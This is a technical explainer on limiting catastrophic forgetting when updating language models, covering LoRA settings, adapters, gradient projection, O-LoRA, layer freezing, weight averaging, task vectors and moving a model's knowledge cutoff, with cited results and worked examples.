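The best learning rate for learning a new task is about ten times higher with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab estimated a ratio of 9.8 from 14 models, and suggests a ratio of about 15 for runs of under roughly 100 steps. If full fine-tuning works well at 1 × 10⁻⁵, a LoRA search could start at 1 × 10⁻⁴. Biderman and colleagues recommend the highest rate that allows stable training, but this is risky when old abilities must be preserved, because high rates produce more intruder dimensions. The search should include lower rates and judge each run on both new-task gains and retention. Joshi and colleagues have not yet tested their selection rules on low-rank training, but the rules do not depend on which weights are trained.

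Large batches are also worth avoiding, since they slowed learning more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning in some of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments. If a well-tuned adapter still forgets too much, the developer can add replay or a weight penalty such as that of Sliwa and colleagues.

LoRA doesn't always save time. Thinking Machines Lab calculated in *LoRA Without Regret* that it needs slightly more than two thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning, but Biderman and colleagues found that standard software tended to run LoRA more slowly than full fine-tuning at the same batch size. Hugging Face has a guide, also called *LoRA Without Regret*, with instructions for reproducing the lab's experiments using an open-source training library.

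### One adapter per update

A developer who makes many updates can merge each adapter into the model before training the next, or keep them all separate. Shuttleworth and colleagues tested merging by training RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA, at every rank, than with full fine-tuning, and the lowest ranks did worst. Each merged adapter added its own intruder dimensions, and these accumulated, so the researchers recommend keeping adapters separate.

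Results differ in other experiments with sequences of tasks. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), LoRA reduced average forgetting in BERT, another small text model, from 19.9% to 0.6%. But its final average accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 64.5% for full fine-tuning. Since the LoRA model forgot so little, it must have learned the tasks less well in the first place. Merging adapters also helped in Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' experiments with 100 sets of questions, though it worked best alongside other protections.

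Separate adapters avoid this accumulation. The base model never changes, so switching an adapter off restores the original behavior exactly, and a developer can withdraw a bad update without retraining. Adapters take little storage, and a single server can keep many in memory and use different ones for different requests at once. However, an adapter can still cause forgetting while it is switched on. For example, if training an adapter on contracts weakens instruction following, the model will follow instructions less well whenever it uses that adapter to answer questions about contracts.

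The system also needs a way to choose the right adapter. A product with a single purpose, such as a contract-review tool, can easily do this by always loading the same one. A general assistant has to infer which adapter to use from the request, and its mistakes reduce the benefit of the update. Suppose an adapter scores 80% on its subject, the base model scores 50%, and the system picks the adapter for nine out of ten relevant questions and the base model for the rest. The overall score is then 77%. Tests of the update should therefore include the selection step as well as the adapter.

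Some updates don't suit this arrangement. News about a change of government could matter to almost any request, so an adapter containing it would have to stay on all the time. A question about a biology laboratory's contract might need two adapters at once. The developer can add both to the base model, but neither was trained with the other present, so the developer has to test the combination as if it were a new model.

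## Protected directions and frozen layers

A low-rank adapter limits how many directions an update can change, but the new data determines which ones. A developer can also restrict which directions change by protecting those that old inputs use or by freezing whole parts of the model.

### Updates that leave old outputs unchanged

A layer's weight matrix W turns an input vector *x* into the output W*x*, so an update ΔW changes that output by ΔW*x*. If ΔW*x* is zero for every old input, the layer's outputs for those inputs stay the same, however large the update is.

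For one training example, the gradient for W is δ*x*ᵀ, where δ is the error at the layer's output. Every row of this gradient is a multiple of the input, so a plain gradient step changes old outputs only to the extent that new inputs overlap with old ones. Saha, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning*, use this to remove the overlap:

1. After training on a task, run a sample of its examples through the network and record the inputs each layer receives.
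2. Find the main directions of those inputs with a singular value decomposition. Keep the fewest directions that account for a chosen share of the inputs' total squared length, such as 95%, and store them as the columns of a matrix M.
3. During the next task, replace each layer's gradient G with G − GMMᵀ. This subtracts the part of every row that lies along the stored directions.
4. After that task, add any important input directions that M does not already contain.

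Suppose a layer has three inputs and one output, and all its old inputs lie along *m* = (0.6, 0.8, 0). A new example has the input (2, 1, 2) and an error of 1, so its gradient is also (2, 1, 2). The gradient's dot product with *m* is 2. Subtracting 2*m* = (1.2, 1.6, 0) from the gradient leaves (0.8, −0.6, 2).

At a learning rate of 0.1, the original gradient would change the output for the old input (3, 4, 0) by −1.0, while the projected gradient leaves it unchanged. The projected gradient also changes the output for the new example by −0.5 instead of −0.9, so the update makes less progress on the new task.

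Saha and colleagues trained with plain gradient descent. Adam rescales each weight's step separately, so it can move the weights along a protected direction even after the gradient has been projected. Its first step depends almost entirely on the signs of the gradient's entries, so here it would move the weights by −0.1 × (1, −1, 1) and change the old output by 0.1. Anyone using Adam needs to project the final step as well as the gradient.

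On ten image-recognition tasks, gradient projection caused practically no forgetting. Its final average accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 68.8% for elastic weight consolidation and 79.6% for a network that learned all the tasks together. But the method uses up free directions, and a network with none left can't learn anything more. After five dissimilar datasets, Saha and colleagues had already protected 78% of the gradient space.

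### Protection across many layers

If the projection is exact in every layer, it protects the whole network. The first layer gives the same outputs for old inputs, so the second receives the same inputs as before, and so on. The nonlinear functions between layers don't change this, because they give identical outputs for identical inputs.

In practice, the stored directions cover most but not all of the old inputs, so the first layer's outputs shift slightly. A nonlinear function can turn a small shift into a qualitative change. For example, a unit that outputs zero for negative values will switch on if its input moves from −0.1 to 0.1. The next layer may then receive old examples as vectors outside the directions stored for it.

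*Projector Subspace Optimization for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (Yu, Cheng and Zhang, 2026) avoids this problem by training only the last layer of the projector, which converts image features into inputs for a language model. Everything before that layer stays frozen, so the stored statistics about old images remain valid throughout the updates. The method trains only 0.52 million weights on LLaVA, and it did better than other methods without replay on two sets of tasks. Text does not pass through the projector, so these updates can't damage or improve the model's text-only behavior.

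### O-LoRA

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, applied a related idea to adapters. Their method, O-LoRA, gives each task its own adapter, freezes the earlier ones and penalizes overlap with them. For an adapter written as BA, the loss is

loss = new loss + λ × sum over earlier adapters *i* of the squared entries of B*ᵢ*ᵀB

The original paper writes adapters as AB, so its penalty uses AᵢᵀA. In both notations, the penalty applies to the matrix that determines which directions in the layer's output an adapter can change. It does not restrict which inputs the adapter responds to.

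O-LoRA can change old outputs even when its orthogonality penalty is zero. Suppose an earlier adapter writes along (1, 0) and a new one writes along (0, 1), so the two are orthogonal. If the new adapter responds to an old input with a strength of 2, it still shifts the layer's output by (0, 2), which changes the input to later layers.

O-LoRA relies on the assumption that an adapter's directions approximate those of its task's gradient. If they do, the dot product between the old gradient and the new update is zero, so the old loss stays the same to first order, though the curvature term can still change it. The penalty also covers only tasks that have their own adapters. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* that the penalty does not measure whether a direction matters to abilities from pretraining.

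A later method, InfLoRA, is closer to gradient projection. According to *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2025), it makes one of the adapter's two matrices orthogonal to the gradients of old tasks, freezes that matrix, and trains only the other.

Wang, Chen and colleagues tested O-LoRA on T5-large, an older language model, with sequences of 5 and 15 tasks. The table shows average accuracy across all tasks after training on the last one.

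| Training | 5 tasks | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 28.5 | 7.4 |
| One adapter for all tasks | 43.7 | 1.6 |
| New adapter per task, no penalty | 66.4 | 61.2 |
| O-LoRA | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| All tasks trained together | 80.0 | 76.5 |

Most of the improvement over a single adapter came from adding an adapter for each task and freezing the old ones. The orthogonality penalty contributed another 9.4 points on the short sequence and 8.4 on the long one.

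Strict orthogonality also limits the number of updates. A layer with 4,096 outputs has 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, and a rank-16 adapter uses 16 of them, so at most 4,096 / 16 = 256 updates fit. If existing abilities needed 90% of the directions, only 25 would fit. O-LoRA's penalty allows some overlap, so training could continue past the limit with weaker protection. Lower ranks leave more room, and on the smaller T5-base, rank 2 scored only slightly below rank 16 (73.0 against 74.2). Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that sequences of hundreds of tasks need further study.

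### Choosing directions from the weights

Developers who lack old data can look for important directions in the weights. In *Sculpting Subspaces*, Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues (2025) assume that a weight matrix's strongest directions, those with the largest singular values, hold most of what the model has learned. They train all the weights but remove the part of each gradient that connects strong input directions to strong output directions. On T5-large and Llama-2-7B, average accuracy was up to 7% higher than with O-LoRA.

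This projection is weaker than that of Saha and colleagues, because a strong input direction can still produce changes along weak output directions. The researchers checked their assumption by deleting weak directions from pretrained models, which hardly affected performance. However, enlarging a weak direction may do harm even if deleting it does not. The intruder dimensions that Shuttleworth and colleagues linked to forgetting were new directions that had become strong.

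Wang, Zhang and colleagues choose which directions to train for each task. They estimate how much changing each direction would help the new task and how much it would alter the layer's outputs on public general text, then train the directions with the best trade-off. They developed this method because a low rank alone did not control forgetting in plain LoRA. When they trained the same model separately on each of the eight TRACE tasks, the drop in its school mathematics performance varied widely between tasks. Training only the singular values, with every direction fixed, made retention more consistent but limited learning.

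### Does orthogonality itself help?

Results from other variants of O-LoRA are less convincing. *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning* (Cao and Wu, 2025) multiplies each weight by a factor instead of adding to it, which is meant to preserve the structure of the weights. This method averaged 79.6 on the five-task sequence, compared with 78.8 for N-LoRA, the best earlier method, and 80.0 for training on all tasks together. On 15 tasks, the gain over earlier methods was only 0.2 points. The small gain probably has a cause other than orthogonality, because the factors are exponentials and therefore always positive, so the matrices in the exact version of the penalty can never be orthogonal.

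Meng (2026) introduced Orthogonal Subspace Wake-up in *Beyond Retention*. The method briefly trains on a few old examples to find the important gradient directions, then removes those directions from the new task's gradients. Meng trained Qwen-1.5B on stance classification, meeting summaries, Python code and science questions, in that order.

| Final score | Ordinary sequential training | Replay | Subspace Wake-up |
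|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | 63.0 | 76.0 | 61.0 |
| Summaries | 29.68 | 33.83 | 26.99 |
| Python code | 10.50 | 8.37 | 10.57 |
| Science | 73.0 | 67.0 | 73.0 |

Meng's method scored only 0.07 points higher on code than training with no protection, and it did worse on both of the other old tasks. Meng still presents the code result as a guarantee of safety for structured skills. The method also passes the projected gradient to an optimizer such as AdamW, which can undo part of the projection.

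Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, asks when separating adapters helps at all. The paper proposes the formula

forgetting = α (1 − cos² θ) + β

where θ is the smallest angle between the gradient directions of two tasks. On artificial tasks, α was 1.93, β was −0.07, and the term in parentheses had a correlation of 0.994 with forgetting. A positive α means that perpendicular tasks cause the most forgetting, which is the opposite of what O-LoRA assumes. It is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own derivation, in which the first-order harm disappears at 90 degrees.

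On real image tasks, forgetting tended to fall as the angle grew (a correlation of −0.51). Steele attributes the negative correlation to differences in task difficulty and reports a positive correlation of 0.53 in a layer-by-layer analysis. Because the sign of the correlation depends on the analysis, the formula is not a reliable way to predict forgetting.

The paper's comparison of methods is more useful. O-LoRA was not significantly better than plain LoRA on the image tasks (p = 0.73), and the tasks' gradient directions were already about 60 degrees apart without O-LoRA's penalty. This experiment used a small image classifier, but it suggests measuring the overlap between adapters before adopting a method that reduces it.

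### Adding blocks and freezing half the weights

Freezing is simpler than projection because it requires no record of old inputs. LLaMA Pro (2024) used a form of freezing called block expansion. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each of which adds its output to a running total. The developer inserts copies of some blocks, sets their output matrices to zero so that they initially add nothing, and trains only the copies.

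As with a separate adapter, removing the new blocks restores the original model, but the blocks can still cause forgetting while they are in place. They also make the model slower. Adding four blocks to a stack of 32 increases its computation by an eighth.

Half fine-tuning, also from 2024, freezes about half of the weights in each round of training and updates the rest, selecting a new half to freeze each time. It adds no parameters to the model. If the trained weights move no further than they would in full fine-tuning, the squared distance from the old model falls by about half, which should reduce forgetting for small updates. A lower learning rate can have the same effect, so it is the natural baseline for this method.

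### Freezing the middle layers for a new language

Another option is to choose which layers to train by their function. In *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models*, Owodunni and Kumar (2025) start from evidence that multilingual models process text in three stages. Early layers handle the input language, middle layers work mostly in English, and the last layers convert the result back. Their method, LayRA, trains rank-8 adapters in the first ten and last two layers, along with the input and output vectors for tokens, and freezes everything else.

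In the LayRA experiments, separate copies of Llama 3.1 8B were trained on Swahili, Urdu and Galician, with about 1.2 billion tokens for each language. On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the original model averaged 47.6% across languages. After training on Urdu, the average fell to 37.6% when all the weights were trained, 44.8% with adapters in every layer, and 45.6% with LayRA. After training on Swahili, LayRA's average was slightly lower than with adapters in every layer (46.6% against 46.8%), and its score on Swahili itself was also lower (45.3% against 47.7%).

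Most of the benefit therefore came from using adapters, and freezing the middle layers had a smaller, less consistent effect. Because LayRA also trains the output vectors, it might benefit from the larger ε that Han and colleagues used in Adam.

### Training narrow parts of each layer

Zhu, Gong and colleagues report a much larger effect from freezing in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?* (2025). They trained models that accept images on five skills in sequence: identifying birds, counting objects, answering medical questions, reading text and reading clocks. They compared training different parts of each layer.

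The feed-forward part of each layer has "gate" and "up" matrices, which detect features, and a "down" matrix, which adds the result to the running total. The first number in the table is the average gain on each new skill just after training on it, and the second is the final change on eight other tests. Both are in percentage points.

| Trained part | LLaVA-OneVision | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
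| Whole language model | 31.8 / −23.3 | 36.2 / −35.9 | 16.8 / −24.6 |
| All feed-forward matrices | 31.1 / −15.7 | 34.9 / −16.3 | 17.7 / −10.9 |
| Gate and up only | 30.5 / −2.1 | 28.0 / −8.7 | 16.8 / −4.6 |
| Attention only | 24.9 / −0.6 | 28.3 / −7.7 | 16.1 / +0.6 |

On LLaVA-OneVision, freezing the down matrices preserved almost all the learning and removed most of the forgetting. Training only attention caused the least forgetting on all three models, though LLaVA-NeXT still lost nearly eight points.

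Much of this forgetting was a change in how the models answered. After LLaVA-OneVision learned to count with all its feed-forward matrices trainable, it gave number tokens a higher probability even when captioning pictures. One caption read "There are 2 photos in the photo". This bias had a correlation of 0.84 with forgetting across training steps and methods. Later training on another skill partly reversed the loss. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the down matrices caused much of the bias because they write directly to the total that determines the next token.

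It is unclear whether the same choice would protect a text model that has to learn new facts. In the adapter experiments described earlier, training only the attention matrices reduced learning and did not consistently improve retention compared with full fine-tuning.

### From short classification tasks to assistants

Much of the evidence for O-LoRA and its successors comes from the same five datasets, in which a model assigns each news article, review, question or encyclopedia entry a label from a given list. The usual score does not measure the abilities the model had before this training. The best methods now score within a point of a model trained on all five tasks together, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

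One test in the O-LoRA paper is closer to the needs of an assistant. Wang, Chen and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B, which scored 37.5 on MMLU, on the five classification tasks. Its score fell to 23.3 with one shared adapter, 28.6 with separate adapters and no penalty, and 33.6 with O-LoRA. Guessing scores about 25, so O-LoRA preserved about two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing. O-LoRA therefore helped preserve abilities outside the training sequence, but losing a third of that advantage after five simple tasks would be unacceptable in most products.

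Results on these sequences therefore apply mainly to a series of narrow updates with known boundaries, such as adding one document category after another. In a general assistant, most of the abilities at risk predate the first adapter, so separating new adapters from one another does little to protect them. Partial freezing is easier to try first. A developer can repeat a well-tuned run training only the attention matrices, then only the gate and up matrices, and compare how much the model learns and how much it retains. If neither works well enough, projection based on inputs from general text suits the problem better than O-LoRA, although it has been tested less on language models.

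## Averaging old and new weights

Freezing and projection limit an update during training, whereas averaging happens afterwards. The developer trains the model normally, then takes a weighted average of its weights from before and after the update. This needs no old data or further training, so comparing ten different averages requires only ten rounds of testing.

Write θ₀ for the old weights and θ₁ for the updated ones. The averaged model is

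θ(α) = (1 − α) θ₀ + α θ₁ = θ₀ + α (θ₁ − θ₀)

where the mixing weight α runs from 0 (the old model) to 1 (the updated model). In the second form, averaging keeps the direction of the update and shortens it. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) introduced the method for image classifiers under the name WiSE-FT. The averaged classifiers did better than fine-tuned ones on images unlike the training data, and stayed accurate on images similar to it.

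### Why averaging can pay

Suppose that both losses are quadratic along the straight line between the two models, with the old loss lowest at the old model and the new loss lowest at the updated one. If the full update lowers the new loss by G and raises the old loss by F, then

new loss = lowest value + G (1 − α)²

old loss = lowest value + F α²

The new loss starts G above its lowest value, so the gain at mixing weight α is G − G(1 − α)² = G(2α − α²). At the midpoint, where α is ½, the averaged model has three quarters of the gain (¾G) and one quarter of the forgetting (¼F).

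Averaging works because, near the updated weights, the loss on the new data is almost flat while the loss on the old data is at its steepest. Undoing the last tenth of the update gives up 1% of the gain and removes 19% of the forgetting. If the full update produces a gain of G and forgetting of F, the gain minus the forgetting is largest when the fraction of the update kept is α = G / (G + F). When G = F, the best choice is the midpoint, where the net gain is G/2, compared with zero for the full update.

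Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, report results that can test this rule. They continued the pretraining of models with 4 to 12 billion weights on about 12 billion tokens of legal or German text, then averaged each updated model's weights with those of the original. The table gives the range over five experiments, as percentages of the full update's effect. The accuracy column covers multiple-choice tests of knowledge, reasoning, common sense and languages.

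| α | Gain on new text, rule | Gain on new text, measured | Rise in general loss, rule | Rise in general loss, measured | Drop in accuracy, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36 | 28–51 | 4 | 5–7 | 0–2 |
| 0.4 | 64 | 55–75 | 16 | 22–27 | 2–10 |
| 0.6 | 84 | 80–92 | 36 | 45–53 | 17–31 |
| 0.8 | 96 | 94–100 | 64 | 70–72 | 47–62 |

The rule predicts the gain fairly well but underestimates the rise in loss on general text. Accuracy worsened less than loss did. At a mixing weight of 0.4, the models kept more than half of the gain, and their accuracy fell by at most a tenth as much as it did with the full update.

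### When averaging fails

The rule fails if there is a barrier between the models, meaning a stretch of the line between them where the loss is higher than at either end. Consider a network with two hidden units. Each unit multiplies the input by its weight and outputs zero if the result is negative, and the network adds the two outputs. With weights of 1 and −1, or −1 and 1, the network computes the absolute value of its input. Averaging these two versions gives weights of 0 and 0, so the resulting network always outputs zero. It fails at a task both originals do perfectly because the two units have swapped roles between them.

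Models trained from the same starting point tend to use the same weights for the same functions, so a model can usually be averaged with its predecessor but not with a separately pretrained model. Averaging can still work poorly after a large enough update. Harmon and colleagues averaged Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with its base model. Compared with the coder model, the averaged model had forgotten a moderate amount and regained little. Averaging also failed to reduce forgetting in OpenThinker-7B, a reasoning model. The researchers suspect that training had moved the weights further than in most merging experiments.

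No one has established a safe distance between the old and new weights, but testing their midpoint takes little compute. If the midpoint does worse than both original models on either the new task or the old abilities, there is probably a loss barrier between them, and a smaller update or replay is a better option.

### Averaging compared with other protections

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers that people prefer. The "alignment tax" is the loss of other abilities during this training. They first instruction-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B. In each round of RLHF, they had the model write 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, then trained it on the answer to each prompt that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension got steadily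 worse, while common sense improved at first and then declined.

They compared averaging with early stopping, weight penalties, low-rank adapters and a penalty on changed predictions, trying a range of strengths for each. Averaging offered a better trade-off between reward and old abilities than nearly all of them. OpenLLaMA's pretraining data is public, so they could also test replay. Even with four times as much replayed text as new data, replay did worse than averaging on common sense and translation, though it did better on reading comprehension. The replayed text was about 0.03% of the pretraining data, so it may have contained little that exercised common sense or translation.

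Replay did better than averaging in the newer experiments by Thede and colleagues. The table compares averaging at a mixing weight of 0.8 with the replay run whose loss on the new text was within 0.002 of it. Accuracy drops are in percentage points.

| Model and new text | Replay share | Rise in general loss, averaging | Rise in general loss, replay | Accuracy drop, averaging | Accuracy drop, replay |
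|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 12B, legal | 20% | 0.390 | 0.082 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Nemotron 12B, German | 32% | 0.289 | 0.077 | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, legal | 10% | 0.412 | 0.075 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, German | 32% | 0.292 | 0.019 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, German | 32% | 0.374 | 0.020 | 12.2 | 7.9 |

Replay did better than averaging in every comparison, but the large differences in loss exaggerate its advantage because the replayed text came from the same collection as the general test text. The differences in accuracy are mostly small, and each result comes from a single run. Averaging was at least competitive when retention mattered most. In all five experiments, models averaged with a mixing weight of 0.6 lost fewer points of accuracy than models trained with the most replay, although they learned less in four of them.

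A developer can also combine weight averaging with replay. In image-classification experiments, *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) found that an averaged model performed better on both old and new tasks when the separate models were trained with replayed pretraining data.

Averaging can also make stronger training worthwhile. Chen, Parker and colleagues (*Thomson*, 2026) continued the pretraining of an open assistant model on professional material such as law and news. They tried four learning rates from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ and four amounts of text from 20 to 200 billion tokens. They averaged each result with the starting model in various proportions, then gave every version the same amount of post-training. The best trade-offs came from strong training followed by an average that gave the updated weights only a modest share.

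Lower learning rates, shorter runs and low-rank adapters also reduced forgetting, but they reduced learning about as much. After post-training, none of them beat a model that had skipped the continued pretraining. A long, strong run may move the weights in a more useful direction that a weak run never reaches, and averaging then reduces the size of that move. About a third of the training data was replay, so these results support using averaging alongside replay, not in place of it.

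Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026), in *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning*, compared SFT with self-distillation from a copy of the model that has seen the solution. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems it had failed in all 16 attempts, using nine learning rates for each method. Neither method improved on the original model without averaging. Averaging improved both and removed self-distillation's advantage over SFT. This matters because SFT avoids generating fresh answers, which took up about 90% of each self-distillation step in a larger model. However, the "old tasks" were three other mathematics competitions, so the experiment provides little evidence about unrelated abilities such as following instructions.

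### Task vectors and combinations of several runs

The difference between updated and original weights, θ₁ − θ₀, is called a task vector. A developer who has trained several updates separately from the same model can add their task vectors to the original weights, usually after multiplying them by a number below 1. But the updates may conflict. If three of them change one weight by +0.4, +0.2 and −0.3, the average change is only +0.1.

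TIES and DARE are two common ways to reduce such conflicts. TIES discards the smallest changes in each task vector, chooses the sign with the larger total for each weight, and averages only the changes with that sign. In the example, positive changes add up to 0.6 and negative ones to 0.3, so TIES averages only the positive changes, which gives +0.3. DARE deletes a random share of the changes, so fewer changes from different updates fall on the same weight, and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it deletes 90%, it multiplies the remaining changes by ten. With only one update, no signs conflict, so plain averaging is the natural first choice.

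Averaging several complete models that share a starting point, often called a model soup, can improve accuracy and robustness. The runs might use different data mixes or settings. Averaging preserves what they have in common and partly cancels their individual errors, but it also weakens useful knowledge that only one run acquired. In an average of four models, each task vector has a weight of ¼, which by the quadratic rule keeps 44% of the gain if the other three updates contribute nothing to that task. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) cites an experiment in which merged language models forgot associations that only one of them had learned. A soup is therefore a risky way to combine runs that each teach different facts.

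Branch-and-merge repeats this averaging during training. Alexandrov and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging*, developed it for adding languages:

1. Divide the training data into slices.
2. Train copies of the current model in parallel, each on a different slice.
3. Merge the copies, and use the result as the starting point for the next group of slices.

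In tests on Bulgarian and German, averaging the weights of separate copies of a model reduced forgetting compared with ordinary continued pretraining, and the models learned the new language as well or better. The researchers argue that merging produces smaller but better changes, because separate copies can settle in poor regions of the loss surface while their average lands in a better one.

Suppose that training on each of eight slices of data moves the weights one unit in a useful direction and adds an independent random error of one unit. Training on all eight in sequence gives 8 units of useful movement and an error of √8, or about 2.8. Branch-and-merge with two copies, each trained on one slice per round, takes four rounds and gives 4 units of useful movement with an error of about 1.4. Averaging the sequentially trained model equally with the original gives the same figures. This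 simple calculation suggests that branch-and-merge can do better only if starting each round from a merged model improves the training that follows. A developer should check that branch-and-merge beats a single average at the end before taking on the extra work.

### Restoring an assistant after updating its base

Developers often release a base model together with an assistant version made from it by post-training. The difference between the two can be reused. If a developer updates the base model with new text, adding this difference may turn the result into an assistant without repeating the post-training:

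new assistant = updated base + (old assistant − old base)

*Chat Vector* (2023) applied this to models that had learned a new language, using the difference between Llama 2 and its chat version. *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) calls the difference an instruction residual and tests it on Llama 3 8B. With 500 million new tokens, updating the base model and then adding the residual scored 4 points higher on average than updating the assistant directly. With a billion tokens, it scored 5 points higher.

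*ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (2025) provides the most direct comparison with full post-training. It subtracted the weights of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 base model from those of the Llama 3 assistant, then added the difference to the Llama 3.1 base model. The resulting model reached about 95% of the official Llama 3.1 assistant's average performance. The official assistant had its own post-training, so the 5% gap may partly reflect improvements in Meta's methods.

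Wu and colleagues use the same arithmetic to teach an existing assistant something new. In a method they call grafting, they train an earlier checkpoint, scale down the resulting change in weights, and add it to the assistant's weights. This is identical to the formula above if the checkpoint is the base model and the change isn't scaled.

One explanation of the benefit uses a small model with one component for an old ability and one for the new task. If a share ε of the new task's input goes through the old component, the ratio of the old component's gradient to the new one's is ε / (1 − ε). Post-training makes the model rely more on the old component. If ε rises from 5% to 20%, the ratio rises from 0.05 to 0.25, so the same new data changes the old ability's weights much more.

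Experiments with OLMo-3-7B fit this account. Changes learned on the base model gave better results than changes learned on any later checkpoint, and training the finished assistant directly did worst. Some checkpoints from before the end of pretraining did even better than the base model. But going further back did not steadily increase the gain, possibly because an earlier checkpoint is more likely to have a barrier between it and the assistant.

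Grafting also taught Qwen3-1.7B nearly all of 1,125 invented facts without reducing its scores in mathematics competitions. Scaling the change protected those scores better when the researchers also deleted the small part of it that most affected the assistant's existing predictions, as estimated with Fisher values. The training data for every method also included worked mathematics solutions, which probably helped preserve the scores.

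The formula requires matching weight matrices. If the update adds tokens to the vocabulary, for example, the old assistant has no vectors for them, so their differences can't be calculated.

### Choosing the mixing weight and testing the result

It makes sense to try mixing weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 first, then search more finely around the best one. Joshi and colleagues' two rules for choosing a learning rate also work for choosing the mixing weight. If the developer measures gain and loss on comparable scales, G / (G + F) is a useful starting guess. Averaging can make stronger training worthwhile, so it's best to train at several learning rates and average each resulting model with the old one before choosing among them.

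Lin, Lin and colleagues recommend a mixing weight of 0.2 and report that it reduces forgetting without lowering the reward. In their formula, 0.2 is the weight of the model after RLHF, so by the quadratic rule the averaged model would keep only 36% of the gain. If 0.2 were instead the weight of the older model, the averaged model would keep 96%, and their result would be less surprising. I would test both 0.2 and 0.8 as the weight of the model after RLHF before relying on either.

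The mixing weight can also vary by layer. Averaging only the first third of OpenLLaMA's layers improved both the reward and the old abilities. Using a separate weight for each third raised the assistant Zephyr-7B-β's reading comprehension score from 37.5 to 38.9 and its win rate against GPT-4 from 8.1% to 9.3%. These gains are small, and dividing the model into more parts made the trade-off slightly worse, so a single weight is a reasonable default.

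Spherical interpolation (SLERP), another common option, follows an arc between the two sets of weights so that their average does not shrink. *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following* (2026) tests both SLERP and plain averaging for combining a clinical model with a general assistant. The choice matters little when the models are close, because the midpoint of two equally long vectors is only 0.4% shorter than either if they are 10 degrees apart, compared with 29% if they are 90 degrees apart.

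With repeated updates, the choice of old model matters as well. Suppose a developer makes two updates and, after each one, averages the new weights equally with those of an older model. If the older model is always the version just before the update, half of each change remains. If it is always the first model, half of the second change remains but only a quarter of the first, so earlier updates fade as new ones are added.

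An averaged model has weights that no training run produced, so good scores for the two original models do not guarantee that it works. The full set of probes has to run again on the exact file that will be deployed, including long written answers, output formats, tool calls and refusals. One reason is that saving the weights can round them. In the common bfloat16 format, neighboring values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart, so rounding can erase a smaller change or double it. Computing the average at higher precision avoids intermediate rounding, but the weights are still rounded when saved in bfloat16.

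## Moving a model's knowledge cutoff forward

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training data ends. The model has no information about later events, and some of what it learned goes out of date, such as who holds an office or how a software library works. A search tool can add recent facts to the prompt, but this only partly solves the problem. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which accuracy on news questions fell after the cutoff even when models had access to retrieved articles.

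Moving the cutoff combines several of the methods described above. The developer chooses a checkpoint, collects text written since the old cutoff, mixes in older text and continues pretraining on the mixture. Post-training then turns the result back into an assistant. The developer has to be particularly careful with the learning rate, because pretraining usually ends at a rate too low to learn efficiently from a large amount of new text.

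### Re-warming and re-decaying

Most pretraining runs raise the learning rate briefly at the start and then lower it along a cosine curve. If *s* is the share of the decay completed, the rate is

η = final rate + ½ (peak rate − final rate) (1 + cos π*s*)

If the learning rate peaks at 3 × 10⁻⁴ and ends at 3 × 10⁻⁵, it is 1.65 × 10⁻⁴ halfway through. Re-warming raises the rate again at the start of an update, and re-decaying lowers it again by the end.

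Re-warming the learning rate speeds up learning of the new text, because the steps are larger. But, as described earlier, the weights can settle in sharply curved regions of the loss surface only when the learning rate is low. Re-warming pushes them out of these regions, which undoes part of the progress made during the final learning rate decay of pretraining, whatever the new data contains.

Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*. They used Pythia 410M, a model with 410 million weights trained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a text collection from 2020. They continued training it, without replay, on 297 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a 2023 collection from similar sources. They tried three peak learning rates between 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ and 6 × 10⁻⁴, and the higher ones led to lower loss on SlimPajama but higher loss on the Pile.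 All three runs ended with a lower SlimPajama loss than a run at a constant rate or a model trained from scratch on SlimPajama alone. However, the constant-rate run had the lower loss for the first 100 billion tokens, so re-warming helped only in a long update. The length of the warmup made almost no difference.

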